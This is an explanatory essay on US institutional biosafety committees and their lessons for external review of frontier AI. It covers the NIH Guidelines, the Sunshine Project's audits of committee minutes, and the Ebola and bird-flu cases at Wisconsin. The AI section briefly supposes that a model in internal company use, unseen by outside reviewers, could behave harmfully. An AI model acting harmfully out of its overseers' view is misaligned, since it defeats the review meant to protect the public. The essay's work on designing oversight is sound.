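# What Biosafety Committees Teach About External Review of Frontier AI

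## Biosafety committees and the reviews proposed for AI

An institutional biosafety committee ("biosafety committee" for short) is a local body that must approve certain biological research at an American institution before it starts. Its members are scientists, safety specialists and a few people from the surrounding community. These committees work under the NIH Guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued in 1976 and has revised since. The Guidelines cover work with recombinant DNA, which laboratories make by joining DNA from different sources, and with its synthetic equivalents. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must follow the Guidelines in all its projects of that kind, including those with other funders. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists compliance as mandatory,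 although NIH plans to replace the Guidelines.

Proposals for external review of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, resemble the biosafety committee system. In external review, people who don't work for the developer examine its safety decisions. By that definition a biosafety committee is only partly external, since most of its members may work for the institution whose projects they approve, a compromise that stems from how the system began.

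### Origins, 1971 to 1977

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment. Part of Berg's plan was to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg asked other colleagues what they thought and postponed that part, as Fredrickson, NIH's director in 1977, recounts in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Two years later the technique had spread, and scientists at a summer conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

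Berg's committee published its answer in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on experiments that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and on experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to other DNA. It also wanted NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 150 molecular biologists came to that meeting, held in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. David Baltimore, who opened it, told them that if they could not agree there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the liability that scientists might face, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the participants keener to finish the rules themselves. Science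 for the People, a watchdog group with molecular biologists among its members, asked in an open letter for the public to take part in the decision, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. On the last morning the organisers called for a show of hands on a draft they had written overnight, and four or five people opposed it. The next day NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

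The 1976 Guidelines kept that character. They bind institutions as a condition of funding but lack the force of law. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) quotes the historian Susan Wright, who described the goal as "self-governance". At a council hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, councilmember David Clem objected to "allowing one agency with a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research" and also police it.

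Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts similarly complained that the Asilomar participants had been making public policy "in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law-journal article. His 1977 bill would have taken regulation of this research away from NIH. Fields wrote that August, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, that an independent commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists, would set safety standards and license every facility that did the research. The commission would also have sent out inspectors. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, written while the bill was pending, reported fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. The Senate report argued that NIH's parent department was the wrong regulator because NIH financed much of the work.

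Scientific societies fought the bill hard. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis biologist who had just led the American Society for Microbiology, told Fields that the bill would create needless bureaucracy and give lay people too much authority. More than two dozen groups agreed on a rival set of principles, which left authority with the health department and gave researchers a substantial share of the seats on local committees. New evidence helped them. In July 1977 Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University reported to NIH's director on an NIH-sponsored workshop. According to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, the 50 or so participants had agreed unanimously that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not turn the standard research strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* into an epidemic pathogen.

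No federal bill passed. Wright credits the scientific organisations with defeating Kennedy's commission, while *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) gives part of the credit to the Guidelines, whose success made a law look less necessary. Both explanations are plausible. But the workshop's finding concerned the hazard of one laboratory strain, so it did not address the Senate's other argument, still made today, that an agency should not police research it funds.

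### One application, step by step

The lead scientist first decides whether the Guidelines cover the project. In the April 2024 edition, NIH sorts experiments into six categories. A few kinds need NIH's approval as well as the committee's. Trials that transfer genes into people, and most work that alters disease-causing microbes, need the committee's approval before they start. Lower-risk work needs only a registration on the day it begins, and the committee reviews that registration afterwards. Eight classes of exempt experiment need no registration.

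If the project needs approval, the scientist makes an initial risk assessment. It starts from the microbe's Risk Group, which runs from 1 (no disease in healthy adults) to 4 (serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment or vaccine). The scientist then adjusts the assessment for the quantities used, how the microbe spreads, and whether a new combination of genes could be more dangerous than the genes are separately.

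The result indicates a biosafety level (BSL), one of four grades of laboratory containment. Each level adds working practices, safety equipment and building features to the one below. BSL-1 is the lowest, BSL-3 is high containment and BSL-4 is maximum containment. The level often matches the Risk Group number, though the details of an experiment can raise or lower it.

All this goes into a registration document, which the scientist signs and dates. The document gives the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the organisms that will carry them, any protein the laboratory plans to produce, and the proposed containment. The committee then assesses the containment level for itself and reviews the facilities, the procedures and the training of the staff. A member with a stake in the project may answer questions but takes no part in the decision. Work can start once the committee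 approves the risk assessment and the biosafety level. The scientist must submit any later changes to the protocol to the committee, and must report significant accidents and violations to the committee and to NIH within 30 days.

These reviews require a lot of reading. Zach Adelman, who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that applications ran from 50 to 100 pages. He assigned each one to members who knew the field, or to somebody at another institution if no member did. An Undark reporter also watched three committees in New York at work. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study belonged at BSL-1 or BSL-2. At Columbia, a community member with clinical research experience asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study two dangerous coronaviruses had done enough to keep them apart, the kind of question an outsider is there to ask. The institutions had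 agreed to open these meetings, so the reporter probably saw the process near its best.

### Members, money and audits

A committee needs at least five members, including at least two who have no other affiliation with the institution and who represent the interests of the surrounding community. The minimum of two outsiders stays the same for larger committees. The outsiders can be scientists, and Undark found that they often are. Kennedy's bill would have reserved a third of the seats on local committees for non-biologists with no connection to the institution.

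If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for recombinant DNA research, or require NIH approval for every such project. NIH can also apply pressure in other ways. Some time after 2007, it decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made the committee re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus.

At least as of 2022, NIH did not go looking for such problems. Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of its science policy office, told Undark that "we don't conduct audits, because that isn't really our role as a funder". She described NIH's role as working with institutions on problems as they arise. The agency has offered a checklist, the *IBC Self Assessment* (2014), that institutions can use to examine their own committees. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a longtime critic, calls the system "voluntary,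 not monitored, and not enforced". Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, thinks institutions have enough reason to keep their committees strong, because a weak one invites trouble. She says weak programmes are rare in her experience, though neither she nor Ebright had audit results to cite.

Outsiders have one tool, the minutes of committee meetings. The grant policy in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires institutions to release minutes on request and, for meetings since June 2025, to post them online.

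Other layers sit on top of the committees:

- Federal agencies register and inspect every laboratory that holds select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession US law regulates.
- For dual-use research, meaning work that somebody could turn to harm, a separate local panel called an institutional review entity assesses the potential for misuse or for a more dangerous agent.
- Federal panels have reviewed some of the most sensitive proposals, among them human gene transfer (until NIH gave up case-by-case review of it) and, from 2017, work that could make pathogens more dangerous.
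- A few cities, Boston and Cambridge above all, run biosafety bodies of their own, with rules that apply whether or not a laboratory takes federal money.

### Four ways to miss

A review can miss risky work in four ways, and a repair for one of them may do nothing for the others.

1. The body does not function. It can exist on paper and never meet, as an activist's requests for minutes from 2004 onwards suggested of some committees. Milder failures look more common. Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, and many of those that replied were not training their members or were approving work without the full committee, Undark reports. The surveys cannot show how the committees that kept silent were doing. A more recent white paper, *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), draws on surveys, interviews and workshops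 and still calls implementation "fragmented, uneven".

2. The project never reaches it. Referral, the decision to send a project to a reviewing body, rests largely with the scientist who wants to do the work. In the 2010 survey nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments got a review. The rules also leave gaps. As the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2017) explains, the Guidelines require committee review only for recombinant and synthetic DNA work, and bind only institutions with the relevant federal funding. A laboratory that studies a dangerous natural microbe without altering its genes can fall outside them. More than four-fifths of registered committees looked at a wider range of work, but by choice.

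3. It misjudges the risk. A committee can meet, read everything and be wrong. NIH concedes in the Guidelines that risk assessment "is ultimately a subjective process". The scientists at Asilomar probably erred towards caution, and NIH substantially relaxed their rules only at the end of 1978. That kind of error costs research time. The opposite error lets dangerous work go ahead at too low a biosafety level.

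4. Nobody checks afterwards. Approval covers a plan, and laboratories depart from plans, have accidents and get results they did not expect. The duty to report falls on the scientist and the institution, who both have something to lose by it. Institutions with BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories must appoint a safety officer who inspects them periodically, but the officer reports to the committee and the institution.

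### Why nobody knows the catch rate

Nobody knows what share of risky projects the committees catch, though that would be the obvious way to judge them. There is no count of the risky projects that reviewers stop or make safer, or of those that get past them.

M is unknown because nobody has a full list of risky projects. Exempt work isn't registered, and a privately funded laboratory may have no committee. The reviewers whose performance is in question also tend to be the ones who decide which projects count as risky. Misses are discovered one at a time, after an accident or a reporter's request for documents, so any count of them is too low.

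Counts of C are also too low, because successful interventions leave few records. A scientist who hears an objection and redesigns the experiment before applying has nothing to file. Pollack's call to Berg was about as effective as a safety review can be, and it is on record mainly because of what followed. Gillum and Vogel (2022) also note that shareable records of how to run a dual-use pathogen research programme do not always exist, and that the people who know how are retiring. Because both counts are too low by unknown amounts, an estimate of the catch rate could be too high or too low.

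The absence of disasters does not show whether biosafety review worked. Fredrickson observed in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared in the 15 or so years since. That record is equally consistent with effective review and with most of the research having been safe all along. The value of extra layers of review is also unsettled. Caruso and colleagues point out that no published evidence shows added safety when several committees review the same multi-site project. However, they had designed a scheme to cut such duplication, and a lack of studies is weak evidence that a second review is useless.

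It is possible to establish more modest facts, such as whether a committee met, whether a project was submitted to it, what containment level it set, and how long it took for an accident to be reported to NIH. These facts can explain how a review failed in a particular case, but they cannot show how often reviews fail.

### Three decisions in AI development

NIH defines the start of an experiment as the moment the new molecules enter an organism, a cell or a virus, and approval has to come before then. AI development has no single moment like this, but a reviewer could examine three decisions.

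One decision that could be reviewed is whether to start a training run, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. This review is the closest match to a biosafety application, because the reviewer judges a plan. The developer can describe the data, the computing power, the project's security and the abilities it expects, but nobody can test the model before it exists. A reviewer who approves the plan might therefore want a second review partway through training, when there is a partly trained model to test.

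The next stage is use inside the company. Staff may use a new model for the company's own code and research well before any customer sees it, sometimes giving it wide access to the company's computers. A reviewer can test the real system at this stage. Referral is the weak point, because people outside the company may not know the model exists, even though it could already be stolen or behave harmfully.

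Release is the most visible of the three decisions. A developer can offer the model as a service, which it can later restrict or withdraw, or publish the weights, which it cannot recall once others have copied them. Reviewers have the most evidence at this point, but the company now has a finished product it wants to sell, and the review comes too late to prevent anything that went wrong during training or internal use.

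In late 2026, how much outsiders see of each decision depends on company policy, voluntary commitments and law. The threat of losing NIH funding, which backs biosafety review, does not carry over easily to AI. A university that loses this funding loses much of its research, but frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a reviewer's refusal would need another means of enforcement, such as a licence or a contract.

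## The Sunshine Project's check of committee minutes, 2004 to 2007

In January 2004 Edward Hammond began faxing biosafety committees across the United States to ask for their minutes. Hammond ran the American office of the Sunshine Project, a small group that opposed biological weapons, and he wanted information about weapons research. He later told Undark he had not set out to expose biosafety problems. But many institutions would not or could not send minutes, and his request became an outside test of whether the committees functioned at all.

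Hammond asked only to see the minutes of each committee's last two meetings and to know whether the institution was registered to handle select agents. The journalist Kelly Field reported in *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Chronicle of Higher Education, 2005) that biosafety officers debated on mailing lists whether to answer. One officer offered to keep a list of who had replied, and another refused to answer unless NIH ordered it. In May, Hammond sent NIH his first complaint, asking it to suspend payments to nine institutions that had not answered.

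Eventually, 82% of public universities, 79% of private universities and 45% of biotechnology companies replied. However, only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones sent minutes that showed a committee reviewing research. The Sunshine Project itself rated fewer than 5% of committees "adequate" on public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, a brief in a student newspaper. The two results probably differ so much because they apply different standards. A committee could send minutes showing that it reviewed research and still fall short of what Hammond considered open. The number of committees he contacted is also uncertain, since Undark gives 390 and the Guardian gives 439.

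### Missing minutes and missing reviews

Some institutions with no minutes said they had still reviewed the research. Tulane University, which was developing vaccines against anthrax and plague, told Hammond it had no relevant documents. Its committee chairman explained to Field that members had worked by telephone and email until 2004. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 projects in three and a half years, but its only records were approval letters. Rockefeller University claimed 161 reviews but produced one set of minutes. Emory University had reviewed projects without the full committee or a formal meeting. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii sent minutes of two meetings, then admitted having written them from memory for the Sunshine Project.

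These explanations may well be true, and a review by email is better than none. But the institutions gave the explanations after Hammond had complained to NIH or published his findings, and outsiders could not check them.

NIH responded with guidance from Amy Patterson, who directed the office that ran the Guidelines. In *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, Patterson (2004) conceded that the Guidelines did not prescribe how detailed minutes should be, but said they should still record the main points of discussion and the committee's reasons for its decisions. Institutions could black out trade secrets and details that would compromise security. They could not normally make people travel to the campus to read the minutes, which is what Washington University in St. Louis had told Hammond to do.

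Patterson's colleague Allan Shipp told Field that a committee had to convene to satisfy the requirements for records and open meetings. Tulane and Rockefeller said they began meeting in person after the new guidance came out. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* now explicitly rules out official business by email.

In a second memo that December, *Recombinant DNA Research and Institutional Biosafety Committees*, Patterson (2004) reminded all institutions with NIH funding that compliance was mandatory and urged them to check that their projects had the required registrations and approvals. She also announced visits to selected institutions in the coming year. Hammond thought NIH should cut off funding instead. Field reported that NIH's biotechnology office had done so only once in about 30 years, when a professor took a gene-therapy study abroad to avoid review.

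### Matching grants to minutes

Hammond tried again in 2006 with a larger request. *Sunshine Project 2006 IBC Survey* (2006) announced that the group was surveying all 444 committees registered with NIH and that its letter had reached 436 of them by 20 March. Institutions had about six weeks to answer, and the group threatened to file a complaint against any that did not.

This time he asked for three years of minutes, and he had a way to check them. Hammond worked up the data with Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute in California. The question was whether committees had seen the dangerous research that their institutions were known to be doing. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, set out the method for a subcommittee of the House of Representatives:

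1. From the institutions that replied, pick 100 that have laboratories at BSL-3 or higher. Leave out those that seem to use BSL-3 only for HIV.
2. Search their minutes for reviews of projects that need BSL-3.
3. Search three databases of government research grants for grants to the same institutions that appear to need BSL-3 or higher.
4. For each institution, work out what share of those grants the minutes show the committee reviewing.

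The grant databases supplied a list of risky projects drawn up by someone other than the reviewers, which biosafety review usually lacks. The results were poor. The last column of the table below excludes institutions for which the search found no relevant grants.

| Share of relevant grants matched in the minutes | Institutions (of 100) | Share of the 68 with grants |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3% |
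| Half or more, but not all | 11 | 16% |
| Fewer than half | 28 | 41% |
| None | 27 | 40% |
| No relevant grants found | 32 | – |

Hammond told the subcommittee that a full match was impossible at 98% of the institutions. That figure counts as failures the 32 institutions that had no relevant grants to match. Excluding them barely changes the result, since 66 of the other 68 (97%) still fell short, but it raises the share with no match at all from 27% to 40%. Four out of five of these 68 institutions matched fewer than half of their grants.

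These are percentages of institutions, so they don't show what share of the grants went unmatched. An institution with one relevant grant could score only 0% or 100%, while one with 30 needed all 30 matched to be counted in the top row.

### What an unmatched grant means

A committee may have reviewed a project even if the grant could not be matched to its minutes, because the minutes may have had too little detail to show it. Of the 100 institutions, 73 did not routinely name the organisms under study, and 88 did not routinely describe the hosts (the organisms that receive new genes) and vectors (the carriers that deliver them). The University of Hawaii's 2006 minutes listed projects by number without describing their content, so nobody could have matched a grant to them, however careful the review had been.

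By Hammond's figures, at most 27 institutions routinely named organisms, and 55 matched fewer than half of their grants or none. So at least 28 of those 55 kept minutes in which a reader could easily have missed a project the committee had reviewed. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 27 must have matched at least half of their grants or had no grants to match.

Hammond presented the missing organisms as a failure to follow NIH's instructions, which is a little unfair given the timing. NIH didn't spell out what minutes should cover, including the agent, host, vector and containment, until February 2007, when it sent committees *Guidance on the Content of Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2007). The deadline for replies to the survey had passed ten months earlier. Before that guidance, institutions had only Patterson's 2004 memo, which left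 the level of detail largely to them. Still, she did ask for the committee's reasons in that memo, and it's hard to explain why a project belongs at BSL-3 without naming the microbe. NIH (2026) has since drafted a template for minutes as part of its proposed new biosafety policy.

Some projects may have been outside the committee's remit. A third of the institutions used their committees only for recombinant DNA work, and 7% gave too little information to tell. NIH preferred committees to review work on unaltered pathogens too, but did not require it, so an unmatched grant for such work points to a gap in the rules. Another safety office may have reviewed the project, or no office may have.

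The list of grants had problems too. Hammond and Race had to infer the containment level from grant records. A grant to study plague might pay for work on a weakened strain or for computer analysis, neither of which needs BSL-3. A committee might also have approved a long-running project before the three years covered by the minutes. Both problems would make committees look worse than they were.

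Other features of the study made the institutions look better. It covered only the 100 that had answered the survey, and those that ignored it were probably no more diligent. The minutes also mentioned work on anthrax, monkeypox, plague and bird flu that matched no grant in the databases. Hammond suggested that this was because the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security published little about their grants, or because institutions were using money from outside the federal government. Either way, the list of risky projects was incomplete, so an institution whose minutes matched every listed grant could still have had other projects that nobody checked.

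The matching exercise is therefore good evidence that the public could not use minutes to confirm that review had happened, but weak evidence about how much research escaped review. Hammond mostly made the narrower claim, that it was "not possible to verify" proper local oversight. Race drew a stronger conclusion. The abstract of her February 2008 talk, Stanford University's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), called for "immediate improvement or replacement" of the system. She and Hammond also published a journal article on the committees that year.

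### Utah State, Georgia and the Venter Institute

Better evidence of missed reviews comes from institutions' own documents. Utah State University had a virology institute that advertised its collection of potential weapons agents. When Hammond asked for minutes in 2004, the university called an emergency meeting of its committee, apparently the first ever. According to his testimony, the committee's leaders gave members a list of projects that the committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. By the university's own account, at least 48 approvals were from before anyone had organised the committee, so the committee had not reviewed those projects, though someone else may have. Field's account is consistent with this. It says Utah State sent the Sunshine Project minutes from February 2004 and a list of approvals from 1998 to 2003, then did not reply when asked for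 older minutes.

The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for a federal poultry laboratory where scientists had reconstructed major genes of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. In 2003, Hammond asked for the minutes of the committee's review of this work and learned that there had been no review. As far as he could tell, the committee first met on 23 March 2006, a few days after he sent his second survey letter. At that meeting, the members introduced themselves and discussed the purpose of a biosafety committee.

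The most detailed case is the Venter Institute in Rockville, Maryland, then called The Institute for Genomic Research. It had about 400 research staff and 150 active projects. By July 2004 its committee had met twice in its history, once to discuss the format of its paperwork. Hammond complained to NIH that month and later used freedom-of-information requests to get the correspondence that followed.

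NIH wrote to the institute in October to ask, among other things, whether the committee was reviewing research. The institute replied in December. It had received its first NIH money for a recombinant DNA project in early 1996, but the committee had not formally met in its first years. The institute had found nine projects "not properly registered or reviewed". It said another 116 genetic engineering projects did not need the committee's oversight.

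The committee reviewed the nine projects in January 2005, after the fact. At least five involved pathogens with weapons potential, and the work included the complete genomes of the bacteria that cause plague and glanders. Hammond conceded that none of the nine used large quantities of pathogens, so the immediate danger may have been small. But the committee could not have known that before it reviewed the projects.

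An NIH official phoned to confirm that the late reviews had taken place, and in May 2005 NIH wrote that the institute's reply "satisfactorily addresses the issues". Hammond found no sign in the letters that NIH had checked the other 116 projects. This seems to me the most serious weakness in how NIH handled the case.

 The institute that had overlooked nine projects was also the one that decided the rest needed no review.

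A month later NIH announced that one of the scientists behind the unreviewed work would join a new federal advisory board on biosecurity. When Hammond asked for minutes again in July 2006, the institute had none more recent than January 2005, although NIH said committees had to meet at least once a year.

Records can also make a committee look more active than it is. AlphaVax, a North Carolina company with about $42 million in NIH grants, told Hammond that its committee had last met in May 2003. But a July 2006 company memo recorded that the committee had "met and reviewed" a project change and that work could start immediately. The company had actually emailed documents to the members and then written the approval. A grant matched to a memo like that would have counted as reviewed.

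Detailed minutes let outsiders see specific failures. Hammond learned from minutes that researchers at the University of Iowa had genetically engineered tularemia bacteria without permission in 2005, and that the committee at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had approved Ebola work at BSL-3. Institutions that kept detailed minutes therefore exposed themselves to more criticism than those that recorded only project numbers.

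### Companies and government laboratories

Coverage was lowest in private industry. Of the 20 largest independent American biotechnology companies by 2004 revenue, five had a committee registered with NIH, and only two, Genzyme and Millennium, released their minutes. Hammond called this a 10% compliance rate. But the Guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, so many of the 15 unregistered companies may have broken no rule. Some may have had unregistered internal committees. The figure is better read as the share of companies that joined a voluntary system and accepted its openness requirements.

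Genzyme and Millennium were both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a city ordinance requires companies to follow the Guidelines. Hammond took this as a sign that voluntary rules were not enough. He may be right, but his claim is based on only two companies.

In November 2006 he filed complaints with NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to provide minutes. By September 2007, eight companies had provided at least some minutes. Seventeen had taken their committees off NIH's register without providing any. Five said the requests had never reached them, one said it had suspended its research, and NIH had not yet replied about the other nine.

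After the complaints, about twice as many companies left as released minutes. Hammond's table doesn't give the companies' reasons, and some may have finished the projects they had registered for. But a company that did not need NIH money could, unlike a university, escape the duty to publish minutes by leaving, and the complaints gave it a reason to do so.

Government laboratories often failed to provide minutes too. The Department of Homeland Security's Plum Island Animal Disease Center said in both 2004 and 2006 that it had no minutes to provide. Hammond asked the Department of Agriculture's registered laboratories twice, and only one sent any. The department's regulation required its grant recipients to follow the Guidelines, but it estimated that it held signed assurances of compliance for only half of the relevant grants.

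### Replies from NIH and biosafety officers

NIH and the committees told Field that many universities had misunderstood the Guidelines, which were broad enough to allow several interpretations. Shipp said the aim was to bring committees "up to a common level", and acknowledged that the relationship relied largely on trust. NIH did not collect minutes or ask committees to certify that they were following the rules. Misunderstanding could therefore plausibly explain poor records, but NIH also had little chance of noticing a committee that never met. Hammond had sent about 150 complaints by 2007 and could not identify an institution that had lost funding over its committee's failings.

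People who worked in biosafety disagreed about whether regulation was the remedy. Emmett Barkley, director of laboratory safety at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, credited the committees with the safe growth of recombinant DNA research and feared that regulation would make scientists less open. Philip Chandler, of the biosafety committee at the Medical College of Georgia, wanted a law, arguing that "people who like to flout guidelines can't flout rules."

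Several biosafety professionals who disliked Hammond's manner told Undark that he had found real problems. David Gillum, chief safety officer at Arizona State University and a past president of the main professional association, said "a lot of what he's saying makes sense". Zach Adelman similarly said that researchers at Virginia Tech were used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping" before NIH intervened there.

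The arguments for withholding information concerned both security and the safety of researchers. Rebecca Moritz, biosafety director at Colorado State University, supported openness as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or individual researchers, some of whom had received threats. Hammond, who had made more than 1,000 requests for records, responded that blacking out room numbers and details of security systems usually solved the security problem. Those redactions do less to protect researchers who fear harassment, but the Medical College of Georgia partly addressed this by replacing researchers' names with numbers.

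CIDRAP News' *Biodefense research watchdog group disbands* (2008) reported that other experts thought the Sunshine Project had exaggerated some of the dangers when it discussed Ebola research in Wisconsin and some of the lapses at University of Texas laboratories. Their criticism concerns how risky the work was and does not affect the evidence about absent meetings and minutes.

### Later checks

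The Sunshine Project closed in February 2008 for lack of money, less than a year after it exposed unreported infections at Texas A&M University. "We'll go back to silence," predicted Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers.

The surveys of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 provide a partial check on Hammond's findings, because the committees were asked directly. Both approaches miss institutions that don't answer. Under Hammond's method, bad record-keeping can also look like a missing review, whereas a committee has little reason to invent a failing on a questionnaire. Committees admitted to failings such as untrained members, which makes it less likely that the problem was only one of paperwork.

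In October 2021, Undark repeated the simplest part of Hammond's test by asking eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. An email to the Albert Einstein College of Medicine's committee bounced because its contact address accepted messages only from approved senders or people inside the institution. Six weeks later, none of the eight had sent minutes. Four eventually did, including Rockefeller, which had refused Hammond in 2006. After nearly five months, a fifth, Weill Cornell Medicine, said its minutes were ready to mail. SUNY Downstate never replied.

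Eight institutions in one region cannot represent the country, and Undark got minutes faster from Georgia State, Vanderbilt and the University of North Carolina. Slow answers are also little evidence of poor reviews, since the committees that Undark later observed held substantive discussions. The delays do suggest that some institutions had no working routine for a duty that had existed for decades. New York Medical College (2021) adopted a policy on requests for minutes that December, two months after Undark's request, and the policy did not replace an earlier one.

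Institutions must now post minutes online, so outsiders no longer depend on a reply to a request for them. The J. Craig Venter Institute lists its committee's members on its *Institutional Biosafety Committee* page and promises to post minutes there "as they become available".

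## Ebola and bird flu research at the University of Wisconsin-Madison

The biosafety committee at the University of Wisconsin-Madison did meet, and its minutes were detailed enough for Hammond to find a mistake in them. The university's experience shows what can go wrong even when a committee does its job. Four episodes between 2005 and 2019 involve the laboratory of Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the university's veterinary school who studies influenza and Ebola.

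### Copies of the Ebola genome, 2005 to 2006

Ebola's genes are made of RNA. Kawaoka's laboratory worked with complete DNA copies of them, which are easier to edit, and the committee approved the work at BSL-3. The laboratory had no live virus and did not plan to combine the copies with the other components needed to produce it.

The Guidelines required BSL-4. As NIH later explained, scientists could work at BSL-2 with an "irreversibly defective fraction" of such a virus's genome, but a complete copy did not qualify. A committee could set a lower level for complete copies only with NIH's permission. The university's committee therefore could not choose BSL-3 on its own, and the university had no BSL-4 laboratory.

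The mistake came to light because Kawaoka repeatedly asked to move the work down to BSL-2, which led Jan Klein, the university's biological safety officer, to consult NIH. NIH replied that the work belonged at BSL-4. The university disagreed but halted the research on 28 October 2006, and Kawaoka sent the projects to a BSL-4 laboratory in Winnipeg, Canada, according to CIDRAP News' *Wisconsin lab broke Ebola rules, watchdog group says* (2007). The story became public in September 2007, when Hammond released emails between Klein and NIH that he had obtained under Wisconsin's public records law.

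If Kawaoka had been content with BSL-3, the work might well have continued there. NIH was paying for it, and Hammond said that "NIH disapproved its own project." The Sunshine Project's *Ebola Error in Wisconsin Shows Lax Federal Biodefense Oversight* (2007) reported that the grant explicitly covered the activity that broke the rules.

Klein called the episode "more of a technical violation than a safety violation" in *University of Wisconsin stopped Ebola study after NIH warning*, an Associated Press story in The EDU Ledger. She said NIH had read the Guidelines more broadly than the university did. James Tracy, an associate dean, defended the request for BSL-2 by saying that scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the same material at that level. Rob Weyant, who directed the CDC's select agent programme, confirmed to CIDRAP News that CDC staff handled Ebola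 genetic material outside BSL-4, but it was unclear whether any of them did so at BSL-2.

Weyant also said the CDC did not regulate this material, which helps explain why its inspectors had raised no objection in Kawaoka's laboratory. Hammond told Congress that the CDC was misreading its own rule. The rule covered genetic material that "can produce infectious forms" of a listed virus, but the CDC applied it only to material that was infectious without further manipulation.

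Hammond suspected favouritism. The University of Pittsburgh had tried to hire Kawaoka, and Madison had promised a $9 million research institute to keep him. Hammond questioned whether a local committee could have refused him after that. Klein denied that Kawaoka's status had played any part, and said the committee had done the required risk assessment. Hammond offered no direct evidence of influence, and Klein's decision to take the BSL-2 request to NIH counts somewhat against Hammond's theory. But his question is a fair one to ask about any reviewer whose employer depends on the person under review.

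A later review supported Kawaoka's view of the accident risk. In 2009, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee considered similar requests from a scientist at NIH's own Rocky Mountain Laboratories. It concluded that researchers could safely handle complete DNA copies of Ebola and three related viruses in harmless bacteria at BSL-2, but it worried that someone with the right knowledge could deliberately use the copies to make live virus. NIH therefore allowed BSL-2 for that scientist only, with added security measures, and told other applicants to explain how they would screen staff, restrict access and keep track of the material.

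The Madison committee's mistake was more in how it applied the rule than in how it estimated the danger of an accident. Klein's question prompted NIH to correct it, but that kind of correction depends on luck. The Sunshine Project found minutes from Tulane University, which also had no BSL-4 laboratory, that suggested similar work with Ebola. The minutes were too vague to confirm this, and neither Tulane nor NIH answered the group's questions.

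Kawaoka argued for using lower containment on the grounds that few scientists have access to BSL-4. "Because of the BSL 4 requirement, knowledge of this virus is limited," he said in UW–Madison's *Ebola virus disarmed by excising a single gene*, which reported his team's attempt to make a safer form of the virus for research. He later led a $3 million project to produce up to 1,000 doses of an experimental vaccine that had worked safely in monkeys, according to UW–Madison School of Veterinary Medicine's *Ebola Vaccine Inches Toward Human Clinical Trials*. These are good reasons to study Ebola, but weaker reasons to have done the 2005 work in Madison, since it could continue in Winnipeg.

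### Bird flu that spread between ferrets, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu that occasionally infects people. In 2011 it emerged that Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had separately altered it to spread more easily between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. NIH's infectious disease institute had funded both laboratories. Fouchier told the journal Science that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols*.

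Kawaoka's team stated in its 2012 Nature paper that Madison's biosafety committee had approved the recombinant DNA protocols after the university's biosafety office assessed the risks. That review was about containment. The committee did not have to decide whether the knowledge was worth creating a more transmissible virus, or whether publishing the method would help someone misuse it.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the federal government on research that could be misused, was best placed to consider the risk of misuse. But it could only advise, and no rule required universities or funding agencies to send it proposals. In 2007 the board recommended that institutions screen research for potential misuse before it starts. The government had still not made this a general requirement when the flu experiments took place, and it asked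 for the board's opinion only after the two teams had submitted their papers to journals. By then the viruses existed, and the board could affect only how much other people learned about them.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It met again in late March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers, along with new information about the viruses and about the value of the findings for tracking flu in birds. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year.

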